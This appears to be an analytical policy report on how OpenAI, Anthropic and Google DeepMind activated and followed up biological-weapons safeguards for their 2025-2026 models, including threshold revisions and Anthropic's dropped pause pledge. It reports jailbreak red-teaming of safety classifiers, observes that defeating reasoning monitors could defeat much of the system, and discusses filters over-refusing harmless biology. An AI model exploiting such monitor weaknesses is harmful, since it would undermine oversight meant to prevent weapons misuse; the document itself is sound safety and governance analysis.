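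### OpenAI's safeguards and its outside testers

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on biology that could be used for good or harm. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. Two monitors are meant to catch the unsafe responses. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model assesses whether the content is safe to show. They check user messages, the agent's use of outside tools, and its final answers.

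On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, but about a third of the items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse, bans accounts and may inform the police in extreme cases. Like Anthropic, it runs a bug bounty and has a procedure for fixing weaknesses.

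Outsiders tested these safeguards in several ways:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI had given it the monitors' reasoning and the text of its content policy, which an ordinary attacker would not have.
- The research organization FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities that got past some layers of protection but not all.
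- Sixteen experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

OpenAI says it patched all seven of the institute's attacks. For each of the 16 submissions, it either patched the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. But when OpenAI published these results, it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing. The institute's work is therefore good evidence that the safeguards improved, but weaker evidence of how hard the final version was to break.

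FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat much of the system. OpenAI published this criticism itself, which makes its account more credible.

Readers can't use these results to rank the two companies. Anthropic's public challenge measured how long outsiders took to break an earlier filter, whereas OpenAI gave some testers inside information and fixed the system during testing. Anthropic published more about the strength of individual filters, and OpenAI published more about what named outside testers found.

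OpenAI published only a short description of its security measures, covering access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and specialist teams. It did not state explicitly whether these met its framework's security standard for High capability. Teran, who works for NTI, an organization focused on nuclear and biological threats, gives a generally favourable assessment in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. She praises the decision to act without definitive evidence but asks how well the filters will resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI will detect misuse.

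### Why the safeguards have to exist first

A precautionary rule can require a developer to act within weeks, but the safeguards can take more than a year to build. A research paper had already described Anthropic's filters four months before Claude Opus 4 came out, and outsiders had been attacking versions of them since the previous year. OpenAI had also been working on biological and chemical safeguards for more than a year when it released ChatGPT agent.

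Testing and repairing safeguards also takes time. The British institute first tested o3 and an earlier version of OpenAI's safeguards, and the attacks it found also worked on early versions of the agent. If OpenAI had waited for its Safety Advisory Group's decision on the agent before starting this work, it would have had to delay the release or launch with weaknesses its testers had not yet found.

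Anthropic had said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers, switching to a weaker model for some subjects, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the company met the ASL-3 security standard.

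In the earlier invented example, a pause was worthwhile only if the chance of a crossing was at least 30%, but using safeguards that were already built was worthwhile at 2%. A developer without safeguards may therefore have to choose between a costly delay and an unprotected release, even when the evidence would easily justify a filter. A developer with safeguards ready is much less tempted to interpret that evidence as a sign that the model is safe, though it also gives up less by acting on it.

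Preparing early means spending money on protections that a model may not need and guessing which danger will come first. Anthropic had biological filters ready in May 2025, but no equivalent for the other weapons covered by the same threshold. The lesson for developers writing such a rule is to set a second, earlier trigger for building and testing the safeguards, as Anthropic did informally after Claude Sonnet 3.7.

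### False refusals for biologists

The first generation's extra refusals were 0.38% of ordinary traffic, but that average can hide a much higher rate for people who ask about advanced biology, because most users never do. In Anthropic's own tests on graduate-level biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, about one harmless question in five, after it retrained a classifier with its quick repair method. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix the increase.

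The filters Anthropic tested before launch also blocked either the question or the answer for 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reports this as evidence of broad coverage. But a working virologist might see many of those blocks as false refusals, because the test excludes some clearly hazardous information and its questions concern practical problems in virology.

OpenAI's red-teamers flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about safe biology. The company accepts that its policy errs toward caution and considers the agent more likely to refuse harmless questions than to give dangerous answers.

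Exemptions can reduce the burden only on legitimate scientists who can get them. At launch, Anthropic offered exemptions to vetted organizations with which it already had a relationship. That suits a large pharmaceutical company better than a small university laboratory. OpenAI was still building its programme for trusted users when it released the agent, so researchers initially had to work under the restrictions. Exemptions also create a risk, since an attacker might steal a trusted customer's credentials.

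The successor's refusal rate of 0.05% shows that better engineering can ease the conflict, but it hasn't eliminated the conflict. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic chose a larger safety margin than for earlier models, blocking more harmless requests so that it could be more confident of catching harmful ones.

### The insider change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rewrote a footnote to change which of its employees the ASL-3 security standard had to guard against.

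| | Version 2.1, from 31 March | Version 2.2, from 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Must protect against | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", from people without access to systems that process the weights |
| Need not protect against | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Insiders who have such access or can request it, and any insider compromised by a state |

Anthropic defines the excluded "sophisticated" employees by their access rather than their skill. An ordinary engineer who can request temporary access to those systems counts as a sophisticated insider. The new version therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

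A critic would say that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not meet it in time. The date of the change gives this some support. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would have had to adopt temporary measures or restrict the model if it could not show that it had dealt with most insider risk. Anthropic also excludes the most capable state attackers because, it argues, the model should not add much to their ability to do harm. That reasoning does not cover an employee who steals the weights and passes them to a terrorist group.

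Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" and lists it among its public policy updates. At the launch, it promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders, and some of its controls already apply to them. An employee with permission to request the weights still needs a second person's approval, and the limits on outgoing data apply no matter who is copying the files.

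The change therefore removed Anthropic's obligation to show that its protections against employees with access were good enough, but it did not leave the weights open to all of those employees. "Minor" is a poor description of a change from covering most insider risk to covering basic insider risk, even if the company's actual security stayed the same.

The timing alone does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. In its launch report, the company matched its controls to version 2.2 and did not assess them against the earlier wording. A developer that revises a standard shortly before applying it could show whether it would have met the old one by publishing its assessment under both versions.

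## Following up: confirming, keeping or withdrawing the higher level

Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as provisional. Further testing could have confirmed that the model had crossed the capability threshold or shown that it did not need the safeguards. Anthropic does not appear to have published either conclusion, and it has since retired the model.

### What became of the question about Claude Opus 4

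In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) kept ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and referred readers to the May system card for the reasons. Anthropic's policy did not require new tests, because the update was too small and came too soon to trigger them. The company ran some anyway, but only automated ones, with no uplift trial or expert red-teaming.

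Because Opus 4.1 already had ASL-3 protections, the testers concentrated on showing that it was below ASL-4. This was sensible, because only a finding about ASL-4 could have changed what Anthropic had to do. But it left little effort for determining whether the ASL-3 protections were needed, which the activation had not settled. The few ASL-3 tests that Anthropic repeated gave similar results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. On the two long-form virology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored two points higher than Opus 4 on one and five points lower on the other.

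The last public statement about the status of Opus 4 seems to date from September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 had "definitively passed" the threshold, and it again called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. It reproduces the statement on its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarizes each of its models (Anthropic, 2026).

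Anthropic then began to describe its use of ASL-3 differently. In October, it cleared a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for ASL-2 and explained that it had put Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 because they were more capable. Someone who read only that explanation would think ASL-3 was a measure of capability. In November, Anthropic wrote that it had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", and its account of the release decision no longer described the safeguards as precautionary.

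This phrase probably doesn't mean that Anthropic had confirmed a crossing. The company had used the same phrase about demonstrated capabilities for Haiku 4.5, which it had placed under ASL-2, so it seems to be standard wording for any decision that follows testing. In February 2026, when Anthropic announced a rewritten policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it reported that some capabilities had clearly approached its thresholds but that it still had "substantial uncertainty about whether they have definitively passed" them.

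| Date | Model | Safeguards | Anthropic's position on help for people with basic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Could not rule it out |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Precautionary, as for Opus 4 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Not determined |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Ruled out |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | "demonstrated capabilities" |
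| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Matching safeguards, including real-time filters | "We think it is capable" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ASL-3 | Hard to say whether any model passes; treated as capable |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | ASL-3 | Treated as capable |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | As for Opus 5 | Treated as capable |

### From CBRN-3 to CB-1

The threshold itself also changed. Anthropic called the one that Opus 4 might have reached CBRN-3. The rewritten policy replaces it with CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy describes these people as it did before, with the same example of an undergraduate science or engineering degree.

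CB-1 is narrower than CBRN-3 because it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic had included in version 2.2, and covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that meets CB-1 would also have met CBRN-3, but a model that could help someone make a radiological device might have met only CBRN-3. Confirming that a model meets CB-1 would therefore be a stronger finding than confirming that it meets CBRN-3.

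Anthropic has not clearly made that finding, even for its newest models. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had "conservatively treated" the same way. It gave a similar reason for Opus 5 in July. These comparisons lead back to the first models under ASL-3, whose status Anthropic never determined. The reasoning is sound as a rule for safeguards, because a more capable model should not get weaker ones. But it adds very little evidence about whether the models have reached the threshold, since the earlier classifications were themselves precautionary.

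Anthropic has come closer to a finding in some statements than in others. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected partners, had capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". In biology, the threshold exceeded can only be CB-1, because Anthropic later judged a stronger successor to be below the next one. The same month it wrote of the weaker Sonnet 5, "We think it is capable" of giving significant help with known weapons. In July, however, it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold.

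These statements are consistent if Anthropic believes that its 2026 models are probably above the threshold but is not certain. Its estimate of the remaining risk fits this reading. In April, the company put the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 4.7, with safeguards in place, at "very low but not negligible". For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it dropped the word "very". Saying that a model has probably crossed the threshold is a stronger claim than Anthropic made in May 2025, when it said only that it could not rule this out.

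None of this confirms that Anthropic was right about Opus 4. Opus 5.5 came out sixteen months later, and later models becoming dangerous would not show that Opus 4 already was. If it did, any precaution, however early, would be vindicated as long as models kept improving.

The safeguards have spread to smaller models. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, a year after it cleared Haiku 4.5. It used only automated tests for this decision because the model is not at the frontier. GovAI points out that, under its policy, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A model that Anthropic could clear would not need these protections, but the Transparency Hub lists no such model since Haiku 4.5.

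### The same doubt one level up

With the first threshold settled in practice, Anthropic's uncertainty moved to the next one, then called CBRN-4, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. In a trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than with earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that would have caused failure. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CBRN-4, though it found the case "less clear" than it would have liked. Much of its doubt concerned the threat itself, because the company knew little about what a state programme lacks and how a model might supply it, partly owing to restrictions on access to information.

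Anthropic has changed this threshold more than it has changed CB-1. By April 2026 the successor, CB-2, covered significant help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19 caused. In May, Anthropic revised it "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the July version of the policy, a model must be able to replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

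The later definition thus sets a higher bar for the model's abilities but a lower one for the weapon. It may well describe the danger better, but it means the finding on Opus 4.5 can't be compared directly with later ones. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 because expert red-teamers found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

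Anthropic nevertheless restricts access to some of Opus 5.5's abilities in biological research, including ones with legitimate uses. This resembles its plan for models that reach CB-2, which is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It did not apply these broader restrictions to Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, which it considers weaker in this area. Anthropic therefore does not automatically carry a precaution from one release to the next, and can leave it off a model when it trusts a comparison between the models.

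### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did next

OpenAI had less to follow up, because its decision to treat ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High determined which safeguards to apply, whether or not anyone later established how much the models could help a novice. It does not appear to have published a finding on that question for either model. In the February 2026 system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was still treating its recent models as High in biology.

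A real follow-up would have been awkward for OpenAI because it had placed o3, a similar model, below High. If OpenAI had confirmed that gpt-5-thinking crossed the threshold, it would have had to explain why o3 did not. If it had found that gpt-5-thinking was below the threshold, it would have needed another reason for the High classification, such as preparing for later models.

Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind has published whether its model reached the relevant capability threshold. In November 2025 it stated that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below the Critical Capability Level for CBRN weapons. The company had redefined that level in September, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was also below the level as defined in August.

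The company's position was the same in July 2026, when it launched a programme to help governments and researchers deal with biological threats. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said that if a model were reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching". According to Axios, she said this threshold had not yet been reached and cited the evaluations Google runs throughout development.

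King's statement is weak evidence about any particular model, because it is a journalist's paraphrase and King gave no test results. It is still informative because Google DeepMind adopted a rule in November 2025 that it designates a level as reached if it cannot rule that out. If the rule still applies, King was claiming that the company can rule out the CBRN level for all its models. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether any model passed Anthropic's own threshold.

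Google DeepMind and Anthropic could agree on the facts and still reach different conclusions, because their definitions differ. Google DeepMind's revised definition requires that the help add to the expected harm at severe scale, whereas Anthropic's requires only significant help, a looser phrase that partial assistance might satisfy. A policymaker would therefore learn more about the definitions than about the models by comparing only the two announcements.

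### A laboratory trial with models from mid-2025

The best evidence on how much models of that period could help novices came from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out biological laboratory tasks with or without language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

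Four of the 77 people with a model finished, as did five of the 76 without one. If one more person with a model had finished and one fewer without, the order would have reversed. The ratio between the two rates is about 0.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The completion rates alone are therefore consistent with models being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

Hong and colleagues learned more by pooling the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to compare. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all, and about a 2% chance that they helped by a factor of more than 2.8, the highest ratio Anthropic had considered acceptable when it tested Opus 4.

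Models of this generation therefore appear to have been below the line, although Anthropic applied its line to a written exercise, not to laboratory work. An attacker also has to succeed at several tasks in a row. A factor of 1.4 on each of three independent tasks multiplies to about 2.7 (1.4³), almost at the line. There is no sign in the completion rates that the advantage accumulates in this way, but such an effect would be very hard to detect with only nine successes in total.

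The trial supports only a limited conclusion about Opus 4, because it measured what novices gained from models of mid-2025, when Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable release, rather than from Opus 4 alone. The result makes it less likely that Opus 4 would have transformed a novice's laboratory work. The trial does not address the planning and acquisition of a weapon, where Anthropic's own trial had found an uplift of 2.5. Both results could be right if a model improves people's plans more than their laboratory technique, in which case their technique would limit what they could achieve.

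Anthropic, which had supported the trial, called the results ambiguous and added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. Anthropic did run a virology trial with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to test whether the model gave people access to specialized knowledge about dangerous agents. Participants with the model made fewer critical mistakes than those working alone but did not fully succeed.

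### How a precaution becomes permanent

Once the safeguards are on, a developer has little to gain from finding out whether it needed them. If it confirms that the model crossed the threshold, the safeguards stay as they are. If it finds that the model did not, it may remove them from a product it will soon replace with a more capable one. Finding out could require a trial with well over a hundred people, so a company that considered only its own costs would reasonably leave the question open every time.

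Failing to establish whether a model is dangerous also affects people outside the company that developed it. Biologists still have harmless questions blocked, now by small and cheap models too. Governments lose a warning that they might have acted on. Anthropic had hoped to use the crossing of a threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but concedes that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case". After saying for more than a year that it cannot rule out a danger, a developer will find it harder to get people to listen when it can confirm one.

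A defender could argue that removing the safeguards from Opus 4 would have achieved little, because they would have been necessary within a year anyway. This is a good reason to keep the filters running, but it doesn't justify omitting the finding, since a developer can keep its safeguards for the next model and still report that the last one was harmless.

### How an old result outlives its model

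The opposite mistake is to treat a reassuring result as true of AI in general. The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% applies to models from mid-2025, so it doesn't prove that language models in general do not help novices in the laboratory. By the end of the month in which Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and by October 2026 it had reached Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind made a milder version of this mistake when it included a trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the evidence for its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

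A trial of an older model can still be useful if the old and new models also take the same quicker test. If they score the same on a test that can detect improvement, the trial's result probably applies to the new model too, but it does not if the new model scores much higher. However, quick tests no longer detect much improvement. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that these tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. A developer in this position needs either harder automated tests or laboratory trials that start before a model's release.

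### Telling a false alarm from a correct early call

An activation was a false alarm if the model was below the capability threshold as the developer had worded it at the time, and a correct early call if the model had reached the threshold before anyone could prove it. The developer's decision could be reasonable or unreasonable in either case. In the earlier hypothetical example, safeguards were worth having at a 10% chance that the model had reached the threshold, and at that probability nine out of ten activations would be false alarms.

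A critic therefore needs more than one false alarm to show that a developer is too cautious. If the developer estimates a 10% chance each time that the model has crossed the threshold, and one model in ten activations turns out to have crossed it, the developer's judgement is good. If it estimates 50% each time and none of the ten has crossed, it is overestimating the danger. Critics can check this only if the developer publishes a probability when it decides, and none of the three companies appears to have done so in 2025.

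For an outsider to reach a verdict on a single case, the developer would have to leave a record with the following contents:

- the exact wording of the threshold on the day of the decision, with the test results that would count as below or above it
- the probability of a crossing that the decision-makers had in mind
- a date for the next assessment, and the name of whoever will carry it out
- an archived copy of the model, including a version without safety training, so that testers can return to it after its retirement
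- the later result for that same model under the original wording, even if the policy has changed
- the reason for keeping the safeguards, which may be a confirmed crossing or only the needs of newer models

Corrections also belong with the original decision. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 system card had misreported two of the five scores from a test of whether its models could evade the screening of DNA orders. It explained the mistake in a footnote to the addendum on Opus 4.1, where a reader checking the original decision would not think to look.

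An absence of attacks would not show whether a model needed the higher level of protection. The model may have been harmless, the filters may have worked, or nobody may have tried to make a weapon with it. Only a large enough test of the unprotected model can distinguish these explanations. If 6.6% of a control group complete a task, a trial needs about 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.8-fold uplift. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group, which is one reason their pooled estimate is more informative than their completion rates.

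| Later evidence about the model | Verdict on the activation |
|---|---|
| A large enough trial of the same model, without safeguards, finds less help than the original threshold describes | False alarm |
| Such a trial finds at least that much help | Correct early call |
| The trial is too small, used other models, or applied a new definition | Still open |
| A more capable successor reaches the threshold | Still open |

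By this standard, all four activations of 2025 remain unresolved. Deep Think's is the closest to being shown a false alarm, but the change of definition prevents that conclusion, and Google DeepMind published no figure that would let others check. Opus 4 has published thresholds, at ratios of 2.8 and 5, but no later trial of the model to compare with them. OpenAI has published neither an overall threshold for its two models nor a later result. Anthropic could still resolve its case by repeating the uplift trial with larger groups and the original rubric, if it has kept a copy of Opus 4 without safety training.

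## Judging whether the trigger ran ahead of the evidence

Supporters of if-then commitments can build an encouraging argument on the four activations of 2025. They treat a commitment as a trigger, meaning a condition written in advance that obliges a developer to act. The argument has four steps:

1. The developers applied safeguards before anyone had confirmed that the models had crossed a capability threshold.
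2. What prompted them was a failure to show that the models were safe.
3. So a commitment can take effect before anyone has established the danger.
4. So similar commitments, including commitments to pause development, could take effect in time.

The last step matters most. In 2025 the developers could respond with filters and better security, but a developer may one day build a model it does not know how to make safe. Its policy would then have to stop it from going ahead.

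### Safeguards before confirmation

The claim about timing is true of all four models. A critic could still call it empty because, with no confirmation so far, any activation date would have made it true.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that more than nine months after the ASL-3 activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. In that time it had released at least three more models under ASL-3. If its rule had required confirmation of the risk, it could have released them all with ordinary safeguards.

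That is a good reason to prefer a rule that applies safeguards before danger is proven. It doesn't show that the safeguards arrived in time to prevent harm, because they could have done so only if at least one of the models was dangerous.

### How far the tests prompted the safeguards

We can check whether a test result prompted a decision by asking what the developer would have done if the result had been reassuring. We inferred the answers below from what the companies wrote.

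| Model | Written rule for an unclear result | Likely decision after reassuring tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Treat the model as over the threshold | ASL-3 anyway, at least at launch |
| ChatGPT agent | None | Probably below High, like o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | None | Probably High anyway, for readiness |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | None, but an alert requires a response plan | Probably no CBRN alert |

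Anthropic had a binding rule for Claude Opus 4, but it had already chosen to apply the safeguards. OpenAI seems to have acted on ChatGPT agent because of its doubts, but no rule required it to. Deep Think appears to be the only case in which a test result triggered a written procedure that changed what the developer did. Even in that case, Google DeepMind's experts had reported substantial help with parts of an attack, which is a sign of danger and not just a failure to show safety.

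If a trigger has to be a written condition that changes a developer's behaviour when a model meets it, there was one fairly good example in 2025 and three doubtful ones. In most cases, it would be more accurate to say that the developers chose to be careful than that a trigger fired.

The best reply is that a commitment can change a company's behaviour long before any model meets its condition, because the company knows what it will have to do. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without a policy very much like its own. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the policy. It also helped to coordinate departments with other priorities, such as those that run the production systems or deal with customers who want exemptions. On this account, Anthropic's early decision to activate ASL-3 was an effect of the commitment.

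Karnofsky worked mainly on the policy, so he has an interest in concluding that it mattered. But he says he is "pretty uncertain" whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security. Someone who was only defending the policy would probably have left out these concerns, and I see no strong reason to doubt his account of its effect.

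The commitment therefore led Anthropic to prepare the safeguards early, because it expected to need them. The exact test results of May 2025 mattered less than they would have if Anthropic had waited for them before preparing.

Anthropic does not always treat a model as over a threshold when it has doubts, and the company itself decides how much doubt is too much. In February 2026 it wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It nevertheless determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. It again took a precaution, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

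### Ahead of confirmation, but not of the evidence

Evidence that the model has crossed the threshold is anything that should make a reasonable person more confident that it has. Confirmation requires enough evidence to settle the question, which can be far more.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 5% chance its model has crossed the capability threshold, which is odds of 1 to 19. The model then gets a score that is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. The odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. To go from 5% to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the developer would need evidence 361 times (19 × 19) as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

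A developer that acts at 17% is acting well before confirmation, but on evidence that has more than tripled its estimate. It would be acting ahead of the evidence only if it acted at 5%, before the score came in. With the costs assumed in the earlier invented example, cheap safeguards would be worth having at either probability.

Developers in 2025 were mostly in the same position as the developer at 17%. Claude Opus 4 had come close to Anthropic's limit in the uplift trial and had alarmed outside experts. SecureBio had found new abilities in ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind's experts had found that the company's model could help with parts of an attack. OpenAI's decision to classify gpt-5-thinking as High came closest to being made without new evidence, since the model did about as well on the biology tests as one the company had placed below High.

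A sceptic would object that these tests measured knowledge and written plans, while the danger lies in making a weapon. By that standard, the developers had very little evidence, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has not added much since. The activations then look as if they ran ahead of the evidence, but little reason remains to think there was a danger to guard against. Agreeing with the sceptic therefore does not help a supporter of the argument.

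Anthropic's default could take effect without any sign of danger, because a company that cannot test for a threat has not shown that its model is safe. In all four cases, however, there was some sign of danger. The cases are evidence that developers will act on rising scores and experts' worries, but they do not show what a developer would do about a danger that its tests do not detect.

### Whether the triggers were late

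The filters were running when each model was released to the public, but at least two of the activations may have been late, measured from when the developer could no longer rule out the capability.

By the standard it used in July, OpenAI should have activated its safeguards about three months earlier, for o3. Anthropic had already had trouble showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need ASL-3, and a stricter reader of its policy might have activated ASL-3 then. Anthropic's decision can be defended on the grounds that 3.7 Sonnet provided clearly less uplift than the next model and that its experts were less worried. That is a fair defence, but it relies on the kind of judgement that Anthropic could no longer make for the next model.

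Protection against theft also has to start earlier than a filter, because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, while a filter is useful only once people can send the model questions. A developer that says its new security standard took effect at launch should therefore also publish what protections the weights had during training and testing.

Even when one company activates its safeguards on time, others may act too late, and an attacker needs only one capable model without good safeguards. xAI, for example, does not appear to have announced an activation for Grok 4, despite that model's similar scores on some biology tests.

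The most important kind of late trigger is one that comes after a model has actually crossed its threshold. It is unclear whether any trigger was late in this sense, because no developer has determined whether its model crossed the threshold.

### What the releases leave untested

All four models of 2025 went on sale. Anthropic later wrote that it could implement ASL-3 unilaterally and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The activations therefore tested whether developers would accept some expense and annoy some customers, but not whether they would give up a release.

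The 2025 activations give us no reason to think that a developer keeps all its safety promises rather than only the easy ones. The filters were already built, so either kind of developer would have switched them on.

A defender could point out that the safeguards took more than a year of work and, at Anthropic, help from across the company. This is some evidence that the companies were willing to make sacrifices for safety. But they could spread that effort over many months while they continued to train and sell models, whereas a pause would have stopped that work.

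A burdensome response can also affect the assessment that is supposed to trigger it. GovAI points out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could lead to very burdensome measures or even a pause. Karnofsky reports from inside the company that its risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures" as the company considered ASL-4.

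Karnofsky also describes how preparation for the higher level lost the urgency of the ASL-3 work, because people are less motivated by a deadline they think they cannot meet. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

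A developer in this position can avoid its commitment without openly breaking it. It can conclude, after a long and apparently careful assessment, that the model is still below the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest result. It can also change the commitment before a model reaches the threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense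 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Uncertain test results were one reason for the change. Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It blames this "zone of ambiguity" on the state of evaluation science. The ambiguity had also weakened its case for action by governments and other companies.

This ambiguity was one of three problems. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. On the third, Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft of the new policy. He told TIME that methods for assessing and mitigating risk were not keeping pace with capabilities,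 according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Anthropic, which has the most explicit version of the rule, counts the safeguards that resulted from the ASL-3 trigger among its policy's successes and promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It accepts the precautionary argument for filters, but rejects extending the same approach to measures it could not sustain alone, such as a pause.

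Karnofsky argues that a rule-out trigger takes effect early, which helps with filters but hinders a pause meant to bring others along. The trigger applies from the start of what he calls the "grey zone", when the developer can no longer show that the risk is low but is still far from convincing anyone that it is high. Filters work just as well at that stage because they don't depend on outside agreement. The pause does depend on it, and he thinks people would mostly see a lone pause at that point as "crying wolf".

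GovAI argues the opposite, that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have galvanized others. The argument has some merit, since people have more reason to believe a company that gives up revenue than one that publishes a warning. Karnofsky himself accepts that a unilateral pause could be the best option in some future situation. No developer had tried a pause on this scale when Anthropic dropped the pledge, so both sides were predicting how others would react.

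Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
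- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Both promises depend on evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to carry on when it is unsure about competitors, whereas under version 2.2 doubt about a model counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Anthropic clarified in April that it can also pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but that clarification does not commit it to pausing under any specific conditions.

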